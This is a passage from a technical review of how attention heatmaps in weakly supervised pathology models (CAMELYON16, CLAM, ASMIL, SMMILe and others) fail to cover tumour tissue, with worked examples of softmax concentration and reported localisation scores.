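It would also mean that ResTopoMIL's advantage over those four models comes partly from a newer encoder or a more favourable cut-off. In the later version of the work, Li and colleagues again report that ResTopoMIL beat the strongest competitor by 0.076 in Dice and about 0.06 in FROC. The strongest competitor in Dice is MHIM-MIL, which is not among the four, so the Dice comparison may be fair. But the previous section contrasted TransMIL's Dice of 0.103 with its FROC score of 0.487, and the two may not come from the same trained model.

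The most useful remaining result for attention on a current encoder is the basic model's Dice of 0.412 in Li and Su's table, which is lower than the 0.459 that CLAM reached in 2023 with an older encoder. The comparison is loose because the models and scoring rules differ, but it gives no sign that foundation models have solved the problem of overlap. Foundation models have clearly improved slide-level diagnosis, and de Alencar and colleagues' two slides suggest that they can improve maps as well. Testing this would require scoring the same attention model with several encoders under one set of rules.

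In each half of the table, the map with the highest Dice score doesn't show attention weights. For DTFD-MIL, Fourkioti and colleagues mapped a score for how strongly each tile indicates cancer, and Li and Su did much the same for ResTopoMIL. A paper may call all of these maps heatmaps, so readers should check what the colours represent before crediting attention with a Dice of 0.62.

The same caution applies to an older result with some of the best overlap figures. In 2022, Huang and colleagues trained a network on 5,907 images of lymph nodes from stomach cancer patients, labelled by node rather than by slide. On the five slides with detailed outlines, their maps had an IoU of 0.59 and a pixel-level AUC of 0.85. But these were class activation maps, made by multiplying the network's features at each location by the classifier's weights for "metastasis", so the colour shows how much that location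 adds to the evidence for cancer.

Huang and colleagues also showed maps from a CLAM model for a few nodes, and wrote that their own maps covered macrometastases and micrometastases more fully. Their figures therefore show what a network trained without outlines can locate, but are not evidence in favour of attention weights. The five slides are also a small part of a test set of 201.

### Red tissue that is not tumour

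If the map is supposed to show tumour, every highlighted tile on a normal slide is a false positive. A slide has thousands of tiles, so even the high specificities in the table leave some highlighted. On a normal slide with 8,800 tiles, a specificity of 0.999 would leave about nine highlighted, and 0.987 would leave about 114. The version of CLAM with a separate set of weights for each diagnosis had a specificity of 0.573, which would leave more than 3,700 highlighted.

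That figure may be low because CLAM normally displays the weights for whichever diagnosis it predicts. On a slide that it correctly classifies as normal, it displays the weights for "normal", which should be high on healthy tissue. Socolovsky and colleagues found something similar in a model with only one set of weights, which gave high attention to healthy lining on some bowel slides that it correctly classified as normal. They traced this to the training data. Cancer affected almost all of the bowel lining on the tumour slides, so a stretch of healthy lining was good evidence that a slide was normal. The red tissue was diagnostic in that it helped the model reach the right answer, but a pathologist who took red to mean cancer would have misread it.

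Some of the other highlighted tiles on their normal slides contained dense clusters of immune cells. Socolovsky and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate inflammation with cancer. Inflammation can accompany bowel cancer, but it has many other causes, and they describe a heavily inflamed normal slide that the model classified as cancerous.

Huang and colleagues used class activation maps to examine 24 lymph node slides that their model had wrongly called positive. Five had artefacts, such as burnt or crushed tissue or stray fragments from elsewhere, and three had clumps of histiocytes, a type of immune cell that can resemble tumour. They found no common pattern in the other 16. Sun and colleagues list similar causes for their model's false positives, including air bubbles, uneven staining, dead tissue and germinal centres, which are normal structures where immune cells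 multiply. A heatmap can be very useful in such cases because a pathologist can look at the red area and see that it is, for example, an air bubble rather than tumour.

Even on slides with cancer, some of the red in a heatmap may be noise. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) gives a p-value for each tile that the attention picks out. It uses a basic attention model with UNI2 features, which classifies about 90% of the CAMELYON16 test slides correctly. An ordinary p-value would be misleadingly small because the model has searched the slide for tiles that stand out, so the method corrects for the search. Some high-attention tiles on tumour slides had corrected p-values of 0.05 or more. The test doesn't involve the model's classifier, so it can't show whether those tiles affected the prediction.

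### Small deposits and coverage

The evidence for the first claim is strongest where the tumour is large. The bowel slides mostly contained a lot of tumour, and the CAMELYON16 Dice scores are averages over deposits of every size, which could hide poor results on small ones. If half the positive slides had macrometastases with a Dice of 0.75, and the other half had small deposits with a Dice of 0.07, the average would be 0.41, almost exactly the basic model's score. Neither table reports large and small deposits separately, so we can't tell whether this happened.

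FROC is more informative here because it weights small and large deposits equally. Averaged over the seven permitted false-positive rates, the basic model's map located about 40% of the deposits (a score of 0.395) and ResTopoMIL's located about 55%. Neither score measures how much of each deposit was red.

Sun and colleagues had the data for a better test. Their main collection includes 82 slides with micrometastases and 40 with only isolated tumour cells, and three of these 122 appear in the heatmap figure. With UNI as the encoder, their model separated all 431 positive slides from all 231 negative ones in cross-validation. It was much less reliable at classifying size, putting only 31 of the 40 slides with isolated tumour cells and about 70% of those with micrometastases in the right category. To check the size category against the heatmap, a pathologist would need the map to show the full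 extent of the largest deposit, but the study doesn't measure how much of any deposit its maps cover.

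## Recorded cases where tumour is not highlighted

A pathologist who uses a heatmap to find tumour also relies on the second of the four claims, that all the tumour is highlighted. Researchers have recorded many exceptions, and some matter more than others. Sometimes the model classifies a slide correctly from part of the tumour, and the only fault is an incomplete map. Sometimes the model gives the tumour so little weight that it misses the cancer. And sometimes the model's task is to predict something else, such as whether the cancer will return, in which case low weight on the tumour may not be an error. The colours look the same in all three situations, so telling them apart requires knowing the true diagnosis, the model's answer and its task.

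### Correct answers from part of the tumour

A model that only has to detect whether a slide contains metastasis gains little from finding all of it, because one convincing deposit is enough for a positive result. *Diagnose Like a Pathologist* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows CLAM's map of a CAMELYON16 slide beside the experts' outlines. The map covered most of the macrometastasis but did poorly on the micrometastasis and the isolated tumour cells, and it also highlighted a good deal of normal tissue. The paper doesn't give CLAM's prediction for this slide, but the macrometastasis alone would justify a positive one. This is a single slide, chosen by the developers of a competing model, whose own map also gave the small deposits less attention than the large one.

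In *Improving Interpretability for Computer-aided Diagnosis tools on Whole Slide Imaging*, Pirovano, Heuberger and colleagues (2020) trained a basic attention model on 216 CAMELYON16 slides and tested it on 129 others. Across the test set, the model distinguished positive from negative slides with an AUC of 0.83, but its attention weights distinguished tumour tiles from normal tiles with an AUC of only 0.421. A random tumour tile therefore had a lower weight than a random normal tile about 58% of the time, so colouring the tiles at random would have produced a better heatmap.

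They attribute this to the model needing only one tumour tile for a correct answer. That explains gaps in the map, but gaps alone would not push the AUC below 0.5. If the model gave its highest weights to a fifth of the tumour and treated the rest like normal tissue, the AUC would be 0.6 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5). To reach 0.421, much of the tumour has to rank below normal tissue. The model may have put heavy weight on normal tissue as evidence for "normal", as Socolovsky and colleagues' bowel model did. The calculation could also have contributed, because the weights on each slide sum to one. If tiles from different slides were ranked together, those from slides with few tiles would rank higher whatever they contained.

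The model did contain better information about where the tumour was. When Pirovano and colleagues coloured the tiles by the encoder features the model relied on most, the AUC rose to 0.739. They also tested a model that classifies a slide from its five highest and five lowest tile scores. This model's slide-level AUC was almost the same, at 0.82, but its tile scores separated tumour from normal tissue with an AUC of 0.684.

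### A tumour outweighed by fat

If the tumour's share of the weighted average is too small, the classifier may classify the slide as negative. The best-documented example is test_066, a CAMELYON16 test slide that contains metastasis. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues trained attention models on top of six pathology encoders in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024, revised December 2025). The model with the CTransPath encoder classified test_066 as negative. Its attention was strongest on fat and relatively weak on the tumour.

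The fat seemed to have caused the error, but the map was not proof of this, because a heavily weighted tile may have little effect on the model's answer. The team therefore outlined the fat, asked pathologists to verify the outline, and reran the model without the fat tiles but with every tumour tile. The model then correctly classified the slide as positive, and its attention was strongest on the tumour.

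As in the earlier four-tile example, the tumour tiles' shares of the total had changed but their scores had not. Suppose a slide has 10 tumour tiles with a score of 2, 500 fat tiles with a score of 3 and 7,000 other tiles with a score of −3. The tumour makes up 0.7% of the average, but would make up 17.5% without the fat. Tumour can therefore be dark on a heatmap because of tissue elsewhere on the slide, even if the model scores the tumour well above most normal tissue.

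Kaczmarzyk and colleagues then added the fat from test_066 to the other positive slides to see whether it would hide tumour there too. The fat turned correct answers into wrong ones on 2 of 48 slides for the model built on UNI, 2 of 43 for REMEDIS, 1 of 46 for Phikon, 1 of 42 for CTransPath and 5 of 30 for RetCCL. The total was 11 of 209, so the effect was uncommon. Even the CTransPath model, which the fat had misled on test_066, changed its answer on only one other slide. Most of the slides presumably had enough tumour, or tumour with high enough scores, to outweigh the fat.

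Normal tissue also contributed to other missed cancers. When the team removed everything except the annotated tumour, five of the six models detected more of the slides with micrometastases. The number detected doubled for RetCCL and rose by a quarter for CTransPath and by 4–6% for Phikon, REMEDIS and Virchow2. UNI had detected all of these slides before the removal but missed one afterwards.

### Small deposits that a model discards

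Low attention does more harm when a system uses attention to choose which tissue to examine closely. *Differentiable Zooming for Multiple Instance Learning on Whole-Slide Images* (Thandiackal, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes ZoomMIL, which works this way to save computing time. It processes the whole slide at low magnification, then uses higher magnification only for the tiles that received the most attention. On CAMELYON16 it kept 300 tiles from the 10× view, roughly an eighth of the tissue on an average slide.

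The ZoomMIL paper shows attention maps for four CAMELYON16 slides with metastases. On two of them, the metastases received high attention and the model classified the slides correctly. On the other two, the metastases were extremely small and received low attention. The selection step discarded them, so the model never examined them at higher magnification, and it misclassified both slides.

On slides with tiny metastases, attention was somewhat higher around the edge of the tissue. Thandiackal and colleagues point out that metastases usually appear just beneath the capsule of a lymph node, so attention to the edge makes sense. A map can therefore look medically plausible even when it doesn't highlight the metastasis itself.

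SASHA, a newer system that learns by trial and error which regions to examine at high magnification, also misses many small tumour deposits. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* tested it with UNI as the encoder, and it examined about 28% of the high-magnification tiles. On 29 slides with only isolated tumour cells, those tiles captured 49.5% of the annotated deposits (95% confidence interval 34–68%), where a deposit counted as captured if at least one examined tile touched it. Half of these deposits touched no more than two tiles, and choosing 28% of tiles at random would capture a two-tile deposit about 48% of the time.

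SASHA's AUC for separating all positive slides from negative ones was 0.867, compared with 0.931 when its classifier had the whole slide. The loss was greater for slides with isolated tumour cells, where the AUC fell from 0.753 to 0.563, which is close to guessing. Like an average Dice score, an overall AUC can hide poor results on the smallest metastases because it also includes the larger ones.

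### Tumour added to normal slides

Because real slides offer only a limited range of tumour sizes, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added tumour tiles to slides that had none. In one experiment, they took a single tumour tile, 128 micrometres wide, from a slide with a macrometastasis and added it to each of the 80 normal test slides. In another, they added all the tumour from each positive slide to each normal one. The table compares the results with each model's accuracy on the original test slides. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positive slides and its accuracy on negative slides.

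| Encoder | Balanced accuracy on original slides | Detection rate for whole micrometastases added to normal slides | Normal slides, out of 80, on which the model missed one added tumour tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 0.96 | 33 |
| Virchow2 | 0.959 | 0.85 | 24 |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 0.91 | 0 |
| REMEDIS | 0.949 | 0.75 | 0 |
| CTransPath | 0.885 | 0.93 | 28 |
| RetCCL | 0.769 | 0.40 | 0 |

The UNI model had a perfect test score but missed the single tile on 41% of the slides. That score came from the best of five training runs, which the team chose by its results on the same test slides; the five runs averaged 0.982. When the team removed the tumour from positive slides and added the tile, the UNI model missed it about half the time and the CTransPath model about two-thirds of the time.

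The RetCCL model detected the single tile every time but only 40% of the whole micrometastases, so these results don't show that RetCCL is the safest encoder for small tumours. Its success with the single tile probably reflects something about that particular tile. A deposit that fits in one tile would also count as isolated tumour cells, which are rare in CAMELYON16, so a model trained on that collection has had few chances to learn to detect so little tumour.

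The team also searched for the largest amount of tumour that a model could overlook. They started from a slide with its tumour removed, repeatedly added whichever tumour tile left the predicted probability of metastasis lowest, and stopped when the prediction turned positive. In some cases the model missed up to 1.5 square millimetres of tumour, or about 92 tiles. A single round deposit of that area would be about 1.4 mm across, well within the size range of a micrometastasis.

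This was a deliberate search for the worst case. When the team added tumour tiles at random, most models' detection rates levelled off after about 16 tiles, or 0.26 square millimetres. But a pathologist would have difficulty predicting which tumours a model is likely to miss, because the missed tiles mostly looked much like the detected ones, although some also contained fat cells.

All these experiments record the model's answer, so they show that the model missed tumour, but not how much attention the missed tiles received. A single tumour tile could be bright red on a stretched map even though the normal tissue outweighs it, and a pathologist looking at the map might then catch the model's mistake. If the tile's weight was also low, the map and the answer would both be wrong, and the pathologist would have no warning from either.

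### What newer encoders have changed

CLAM's weak map of small deposits, ZoomMIL's two missed slides and the attention AUC of 0.421 all come from models that used the older ResNet-50 encoder. Lalwani, Bhat and Shah (2026), in *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization*, tested basic attention with the UNI encoder instead. On the 49 CAMELYON16 test slides with tumour, the attention weights separated tumour tiles from normal ones with an average AUC of 0.717, much better than 0.421 even allowing for differences in how the two teams may have calculated it. A random tumour tile still ranked below a random normal tile about 28% of the time, although this type of model has a slide-level AUC of around 0.95. On average, 57% of the 50 most heavily weighted tiles on a slide were tumour.

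The encoder is apparently not the main obstacle. Lalwani and colleagues also trained the attention model together with a second network that compares neighbouring tiles. With the same encoder and only slide-level labels, the AUC of the attention weights rose to 0.953. This was a single training run, and the share of tumour among the top 50 tiles rose only from 57% to 63%, although that share is limited on slides with fewer than 50 tumour tiles. The result suggests that UNI's features contain enough information to rank most tumour above normal tissue, and that ordinary training does not use all of it.

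Attention also did fairly well on the smallest deposits in *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition*. The researchers ranked all the tiles by their average attention in five UNI-based models and took the same number from the top as SASHA had examined. These tiles captured 88% of the deposits on the slides with isolated tumour cells, compared with SASHA's 49.5%. Current attention models therefore usually rank at least part of a tiny deposit in the top third or so of tiles. But that doesn't make the deposit visible, because the top 28% of an 8,000-tile slide is more than 2,200 tiles, and a map that coloured them all red would be little help in finding a deposit two tiles wide.

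Current systems that don't rely on attention to find tumour also have difficulty with small deposits. *One state, many questions* (2026) describes Opsis, which estimates the probability of tumour cells in small fields of tissue. On the CAMELYON16 test slides, these estimates separated macrometastases from negative slides with an AUC of 0.992, but micrometastases with an AUC of only 0.759. In the same work, attention weights followed the outlines of breast tumours closely, with an AUC of 0.942 over 8,830 tiles. A good result on tumours of that kind is weak evidence of how well a map will show a micrometastasis.

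In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett’s esophagus pathology*, Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues (2026) asked pathologists to judge current models' attention maps for Barrett's oesophagus. This change in the lining of the oesophagus can progress to dysplasia, which is precancerous, and then to cancer. The team combined CLAM with 19 pathology encoders and selected the five versions that agreed best with the expert diagnoses. A pathologist first reviewed these models' maps of four slides, one each of normal tissue, Barrett's oesophagus, dysplasia and cancer. The models had classified all four slides correctly, but their maps only partly covered the diagnostically relevant structures.

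For a larger review, the team randomly selected slides with dysplasia or cancer, whether or not the models had classified them correctly. Three pathologists, two of them still in training, rated 35 heatmaps from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the relevant tissue. They could see the original slides and pathology reports, but not which model had made each map or what it had predicted. The average rating was 3.5, with moderate agreement between the raters. The pathologists noted too little attention to dysplasia and too much to dead tissue, inflammation, fibrin (a protein found in clots) and connective tissue.

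The ratings combine missed tissue with wrongly highlighted tissue, so they don't show how much tumour the maps missed or how often those misses came with a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses were common, since the five models together recognised only 52% of the slides with dysplasia and 63% of those with cancer. But some maps of misclassified slides did highlight the relevant tissue. In those cases the model gave weight to the right tissue but still chose the wrong category, so a better map would not have corrected the diagnosis.

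### When low attention on tumour may be correct

A model that predicts the course of a disease may justifiably give weight to tissue outside the tumour. In *Beyond attention*, Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues (2023) trained two models on slides from 95 men with prostate cancer, one to detect tumour and one to predict recurrence. Doctors recognise recurrence from a rise in the blood level of prostate-specific antigen after treatment. The team expected the areas that predicted recurrence to lie within the tumour.

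They compared the two models on a sample from a patient whose cancer had returned. For each model, they mapped the quarter of tiles with the highest attention and coloured each tile by its own predicted score, so that red meant evidence for tumour or for recurrence, not high attention alone. Most of the evidence for tumour lay inside the area a pathologist had outlined, while the evidence for recurrence lay mainly in the connective tissue beside it, where the cells were less densely packed. Earlier research had also linked the connective tissue next to prostate tumours to recurrence.

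The team concluded that areas predicting a poor outcome tend to lie outside the tumour, but they show the comparison for only one sample. The recurrence model was also much less accurate than the tumour model, with a test AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.94, so some of the tissue it relied on may have little to do with recurrence. The map is a reason to study the tissue around the tumour, but it doesn't prove that the model was right to use it.

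*A Closer Look at Weak Supervision's Limitations in WSI Recurrence Score Prediction* (Guruprasad, 2023) describes a model that predicted whether a breast cancer would have a high or low score on Oncotype DX, a commercial test that measures the activity of 16 genes to estimate the risk of recurrence. On one slide that the model misclassified, it assigned almost no attention to the tumour nodule. On another, which it classified correctly, it assigned more attention to other tissue than to the tumour. Low attention on tumour is harder to defend in this model because the test measures genes in a sample of the cancer, so one would expect the tumour to contain much of the relevant information.

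Guruprasad asked a pathologist to correct the heatmaps and then retrained the models to match the corrections. Some maps were so close to the reverse of what the pathologist expected that the correction tool included a button to invert them. After retraining, the AUC rose by about 5% for CLAM and 4.5% for TransMIL. This suggests that the models had not been using some of the useful information in the tumour, although the improvement is modest and comes from a small set of slides.

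## Why attention passes over tumour

Some of the omissions in the previous section follow from the rule for labelling a slide positive. Others come from the softmax, the course of training or the software that selects the tiles. Developers have tried to address all of these causes. A few of their fixes make heatmaps cover more of the tumour, but others have been shown only to improve slide classification.

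### One convincing tile is enough

Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* that, under the usual rule of multiple instance learning, one positive tile is enough to classify a slide as positive. A slide with 400 tumour tiles has the same label as a slide with one, so a model that finds the clearest tumour tile gains almost nothing by finding the other 399.

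For the basic attention model, we can calculate how weakly training pulls on the rest. Suppose the classifier adds up evidence, with positive numbers for "metastasis" and negative numbers for "normal". Each training step then changes the score of tile i in proportion to

(Y − p) × a_i × (e_i − e)

Here Y is 1 for a positive slide and 0 for a negative one, p is the predicted probability, a_i is the tile's attention weight, e_i is the evidence in that tile and e is the weighted average of the evidence across the slide. In the earlier four-tile example, suppose tumour tiles A and B each have evidence of +4, and normal tiles C and D each have −4. The average is 3.99, which gives a 98% probability of metastasis. For tile B, the product is 0.018 × 0.12 × 0.013, or about 0.00003. The first factor is small because the prediction is already nearly right, and the last is small because nearly all the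 weight is already on tumour tiles. Moving weight from A to B would barely change the prediction, so training does little to move it.

Li and Su prove a related result about models with one part that measures the mix of tissue types and another that measures their arrangement. The remaining prediction error limits how much the part that measures arrangement can learn, so it learns little if the mix alone predicts the labels well. By the same reasoning, a second deposit of tumour contributes little to training once the model has learned to recognise the first.

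The most direct fix is to show the model where some of the tumour is, so that a low weight on a tumour tile counts as an error. *Attention-based Multiple Instance Learning with Mixed Supervision on the Camelyon16 Dataset* (Tourniaire, Ilie and colleagues, 2021) added tile labels from a small proportion of outlined slides, which improved both slide classification and tumour localisation. The same group's *MS-CLAM* (2023) also adds a training term that regulates the attention among the key tiles. With 12% to 62% of the available tile annotations, it came close to the performance of fully supervised models on CAMELYON16 and DigestPath2019. The drawback is that somebody has to outline the tumour on some slides, which slide-level training was meant to avoid.

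### Tiles compete for a fixed total

Attention weights sum to one, so a tile can gain weight only if others lose it. The softmax also turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. The two-point gap between tumour tiles A and B gave A 7.4 times B's weight. A gap of five points would give it 148 times the weight, and a gap of ten about 22,000 times.

In *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the ten tiles with the most attention held more than 85% of the total in all three of their slide collections. Yet 129 of the 155 tumour slides they counted in CAMELYON16 have between 10 and 20,000 tumour tiles. On most of these slides, the remaining attention is spread over a large part of the tumour and all the normal tissue.

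The steepness of the softmax also has a use, because it lets a small deposit outweigh thousands of normal tiles. Su, Rezapour and colleagues (2023), in *Attention2Minority*, point out that tumour can make up less than 0.5% of the tissue on a CAMELYON16 tumour slide, so the average looks normal unless the normal tiles have very small weights. If q tumour tiles all score d points higher than n normal tiles, the tumour's share of the average is

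q exp(d) / (q exp(d) + n)

The tumour tiles' share of attention reaches one half when d equals ln(n/q). That takes a gap of 6.8 points for ten tumour tiles among 8,790 normal ones, and 9.1 for a single tumour tile among 8,799. A less steep function than the softmax would give small deposits an even smaller share.

The way a network computes its scores can also narrow its attention. Afonso and colleagues traced one model's narrower attention to LeakyReLU, a function in its scoring network that has no upper limit. The model with broader attention used tanh, which limits how far apart the scores can be. They then tried tanh in the first model too.

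Zhang and colleagues' method, ACMIL, spreads attention across more tiles by setting each of the ten largest attention weights to zero with a certain probability during training and redistributing that weight among the remaining tiles. In the four-tile example, setting A's weight to zero forces the model to classify the slide almost entirely from B. Setting all ten weights to zero every time made classification worse. On a slide with fewer than ten tumour tiles, that could remove the entire tumour.

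On CAMELYON16, this masking reduced the top ten tiles' share of attention from 0.87 to 0.6. The complete method, which also uses several sets of attention weights, raised the slide-level AUC from 0.945 to 0.974 with an encoder trained on tissue. The attention map's FROC score, which measures how many tumour deposits the map locates, not how much of each it covers, rose only from 0.399 to 0.423.

### Why changing the softmax temperature is not enough

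A simpler way to spread attention is to divide every score by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A higher temperature brings tumour tiles A and B closer together, but it also raises the weights of normal tiles C and D. Ye and colleagues, who blame the exponential for over-concentrated attention, propose a normalised sigmoid instead:

s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

a_i = s(z_i) / sum_j s(z_j)

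The sigmoid levels off near 1 for high scores and near 0 for low ones, so scores of 4 and 2 give similar values, both well above the value for −3.

| Tile | Tissue | Score | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 2 | Softmax, T = 18.4 | Normalised sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tumour | 4 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| B | tumour | 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| C | normal | −3 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
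| D | normal | −3 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 2, the softmax gives the normal tiles as little weight as the sigmoid does, but it still gives A 2.7 times the weight of B. The softmax needs a temperature of 18.4 to make A and B as nearly equal as the sigmoid does, and at that temperature the two normal tiles hold 42% of the weight.

Ye and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Suppose h tiles have high scores, between τ and τ + γ, and the others score −τ or lower. With the normalised sigmoid, one high tile can have at most (1 + exp(−τ)) / (1 + exp(−τ − γ)) times the weight of another, and no low tile can have a weight above exp(−τ)/h. Now suppose we want a softmax to keep the ratio between high tiles to at most κ and the weight of every low tile to at most ε. The temperature then has to satisfy two conditions:

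T ≥ γ / ln κ

T ≤ 2τ / ln((1/ε − 1)/h)

This second limit comes from the proof, and the theorem as printed gives a slightly different one. If the first limit is higher than the second, no single temperature works for every slide with scores in these ranges. The four-tile slide has τ = 2, γ = 2 and h = 2. To match the sigmoid's limits, the temperature would have to be at least 18.4 and at most 2.1.

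The theorem limits the weight of each low-scoring tile, but not their combined weight. On the 8,800-tile version of the slide, the sigmoid would raise tile B from 0.13 to 0.89 on the stretched colour scale, so both tumour tiles would look red. But the tumour's share of the average would fall from 12% to 0.4%, so the prediction would depend almost entirely on normal tissue. Training could prevent this only by pushing the scores of normal tiles far below −3.

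The normalised sigmoid also makes a model harder to train, because its curve is nearly flat at both ends, which makes the gradients there very small. When Ye and colleagues used it directly in their model, the F1 score (the slide-level counterpart of Dice) on CAMELYON16 fell from 0.965 to 0.920. They therefore use it only in a second network that guides the first during training.

### The map depends on when training stops

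If different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, slide-level labels give training no reason to settle on one of them. Ye and colleagues measured how far a slide's weights moved from one epoch to the next, an epoch being one pass through the training slides. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a_i and b_i are tile i's weights in two successive epochs and m_i is the average of the two, then

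JSD = ½ sum_i a_i ln(a_i/m_i) + ½ sum_i b_i ln(b_i/m_i)

The divergence is zero if the two sets of weights are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they share no tiles. If A and B swapped weights between epochs, it would be about 0.33, nearly half the maximum. A pathologist would see the red square move from one tumour tile to the other, but the prediction would stay the same if both tiles carried equal evidence.

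In four kinds of attention model and two slide collections, the divergence kept fluctuating instead of settling near zero. The evidence consists of plots for individual slides, so it doesn't show how many slides are affected or how often tumour gets low attention as a result. But developers usually decide when to stop training by how well the model classifies a separate set of slides, as Zhang and colleagues did, and this method doesn't select for good heatmaps.

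Ye and colleagues' repair, ASMIL, adds an anchor model, which is a slowly changing copy of the part of the network that computes attention. After each training step, the anchor's parameters θ′ move slightly towards the main model's parameters θ:

θ′ ← mθ′ + (1 − m)θ

m is between 0 and 1, and values close to 1 make the anchor change slowly. The anchor converts its scores into weights with the normalised sigmoid, and training penalises the main model for departing from those weights. The penalty changes each of the main model's scores in proportion to the anchor's weight minus the main model's. If both networks gave the four tiles the same scores, the penalty would lower A's score by 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38 and raise B's by 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33. In the same units, the slide label raised B's score by only 0.00003. The penalty's effect doesn't weaken when the model classifies the slide correctly. After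 training, developers discard the anchor.

On CAMELYON16, ASMIL had a Dice score of 0.586 and a FROC score of 0.494, compared with 0.525 and 0.471 for DTFD-MIL, the best of five competitors. Ye and colleagues also counted the tumour slides on which the map highlighted every part of the annotated tumour, which were 55% for ASMIL, 50% for DTFD-MIL, 47% for CLAM and 3% for TransMIL. ASMIL therefore covered all the tumour only slightly more often than DTFD-MIL, and still missed some on nearly half the slides. It tended to miss tiny deposits, particularly when the same slide also had a large one, where finding them does least to reduce the slide-level training loss.

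The competitors' Dice and specificity scores exactly match those Fourkioti and colleagues reported, as did four rows of Li and Su's table. More puzzlingly, Ye and colleagues give TransMIL a FROC score of 0.087, while Li and Su give it 0.487. Until someone explains the difference, TransMIL's apparent strength at locating deposits is doubtful.

It is also unclear how much of ASMIL's better localisation comes from the anchor, because the model differs from its competitors in other ways. Ye and colleagues added the anchor and the sigmoid to four existing models, but they report gains in slide accuracy, not localisation. For basic attention, the AUC on CAMELYON16 rose from 0.945 to 0.967. Current encoders leave little room for such gains. With UNI, basic attention already had an AUC of 0.996, and ASMIL reached 0.998.

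### Few slides and easy tiles

CAMELYON16 has about 270 training slides at 8,800 tiles each, which makes more than two million tiles but only about 270 labels. A network can fit so few labels by recognising a few distinctive tiles, including some that are distinctive only in the training slides.

Zhang and colleagues argue that networks learn the simplest patterns first and then neglect harder ones. On one CAMELYON16 slide, the tumour tiles formed two groups with different appearances, and basic attention gave above-average weight mainly to one group. They also found that, on cervical cell samples, the model's error on unseen slides was higher when its attention was more concentrated. This is a correlation, so concentrated attention may be a symptom of overfitting as well as a cause.

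ACMIL addresses this problem by learning several sets of attention weights and penalising similarity between them during training. On the slide with two groups of tumour tiles, four of the five sets highlighted parts of the first group and the fifth highlighted the second.

*DTFD-MIL* instead increases the number of training examples by dividing each slide's tiles into smaller sets that all get the slide's label. This works less well for tiny deposits. If a slide has two tumour tiles and the software divides it into five sets, at least three sets will be labelled positive but contain no tumour.

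Gao, Mao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest gains in coverage in *SMMILe enables accurate spatial quantification in digital pathology using multiple-instance learning*. They start from a type of model that classifies each tile and then combines the results, whereas basic attention averages the tiles first. They prove that classifying first gives even more weight to the easiest tumour tiles and less to everything else, so the map highlights little normal tissue but misses much of the tumour.

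SMMILe counters this in three ways. During training, it randomly drops tiles with high scores. It also divides the slide into small regions and draws one tile from each, so that one easy area cannot dominate. Another network then learns to label individual tiles from provisional labels that the model produces, with the same cut-off for every slide.

Gao and colleagues tested SMMILe on eight collections covering six types of cancer and used tile annotations only to evaluate it. With Conch, a pathology foundation model, as the encoder, SMMILe's coverage was 5–15% higher than CLAM's and 9–40% higher than DTFD-MIL's. Most of the methods classified slides very well with this encoder, and SMMILe was about as good as the best of them, so its main benefit here was a better map. Conch raised the other methods' precision, but not their coverage, to about SMMILe's level. A better encoder therefore seems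 to remove red from normal tissue more readily than it adds red to missed tumour.

A pathologist examined 42 tiles, all from one lung cancer slide, that SMMILe had labelled correctly and three other methods had all mislabelled. Most lay at the edge of the tumour or in connective tissue within it, and only two had doubtful annotations. These tiles are hard to classify because they mix tumour cells with other tissue, and a model can classify the slide without them if it has plenty of easier tiles.

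CAMELYON16 was an exception, because basic attention, CLAM and DSMIL located its tumour about as well as SMMILe did when they used Conch. Gao and colleagues suggest that most of its metastases cover only a few tiles, which leaves less tumour to miss. If so, results on CAMELYON16, the collection researchers use most, may understate how much of a large tumour these maps leave out.

### Tissue that never reaches the model

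Tissue that the software discards before the attention step cannot receive any weight. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a model that grades prostate biopsies with basic attention. It compared conventional thresholding with a trained network for separating tissue from bare glass. Both methods found about 98% of the tissue on average, but thresholding found none in 116 samples (0.43%) and the network found none in 22 (0.08%).

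On slides where both methods found some tissue, the grading model agreed with pathologists about equally well overall with either method, but the choice of method changed the grade on 120 of 3,459 slides with cancer (3.5%). The trained network reduces the number of complete failures, but its effect on coverage is unknown because the study measured grades rather than heatmaps. A pathologist can see that the model never processed the discarded tissue if the display leaves it uncoloured, but not if the display colours it blue, like tissue to which the model gave little weight.

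Some developers leave out tissue on purpose. To save storage, Afonso and colleagues kept a random 60% of the low-magnification tiles on larger slides when predicting a mutation in the gene TP53. They assumed the mutation would affect enough tissue for the sample to include some affected tiles. This assumption is reasonable for a large tumour, but such a sample would miss a one-tile deposit 40% of the time.

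Other systems select the tiles that look most suspicious, as ZoomMIL and SASHA did in the earlier cases. Su and colleagues compare each tile with typical tiles from normal slides and keep those that differ most. This made the tumour's share of the tiles two to four times larger, which reduces dilution, and the model had a slide-level AUC of 0.923 on CAMELYON16. It still missed about a quarter of the tumour slides. This kind of selection is most likely to discard tumour that resembles normal tissue, and changing the attention weights afterwards cannot recover it.

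### Better coverage is not a better explanation

Ye and colleagues attribute ASMIL's higher localisation scores to "more faithful attention distributions". But they compared the maps with experts' outlines, which show where the tumour is, not which tissue determined the prediction. In the four-tile example, the softmax map accurately displays the weights, because 88% of the average comes from A. A model trained to give A and B equal weight may well be better, and its map would display different weights because the model had changed.

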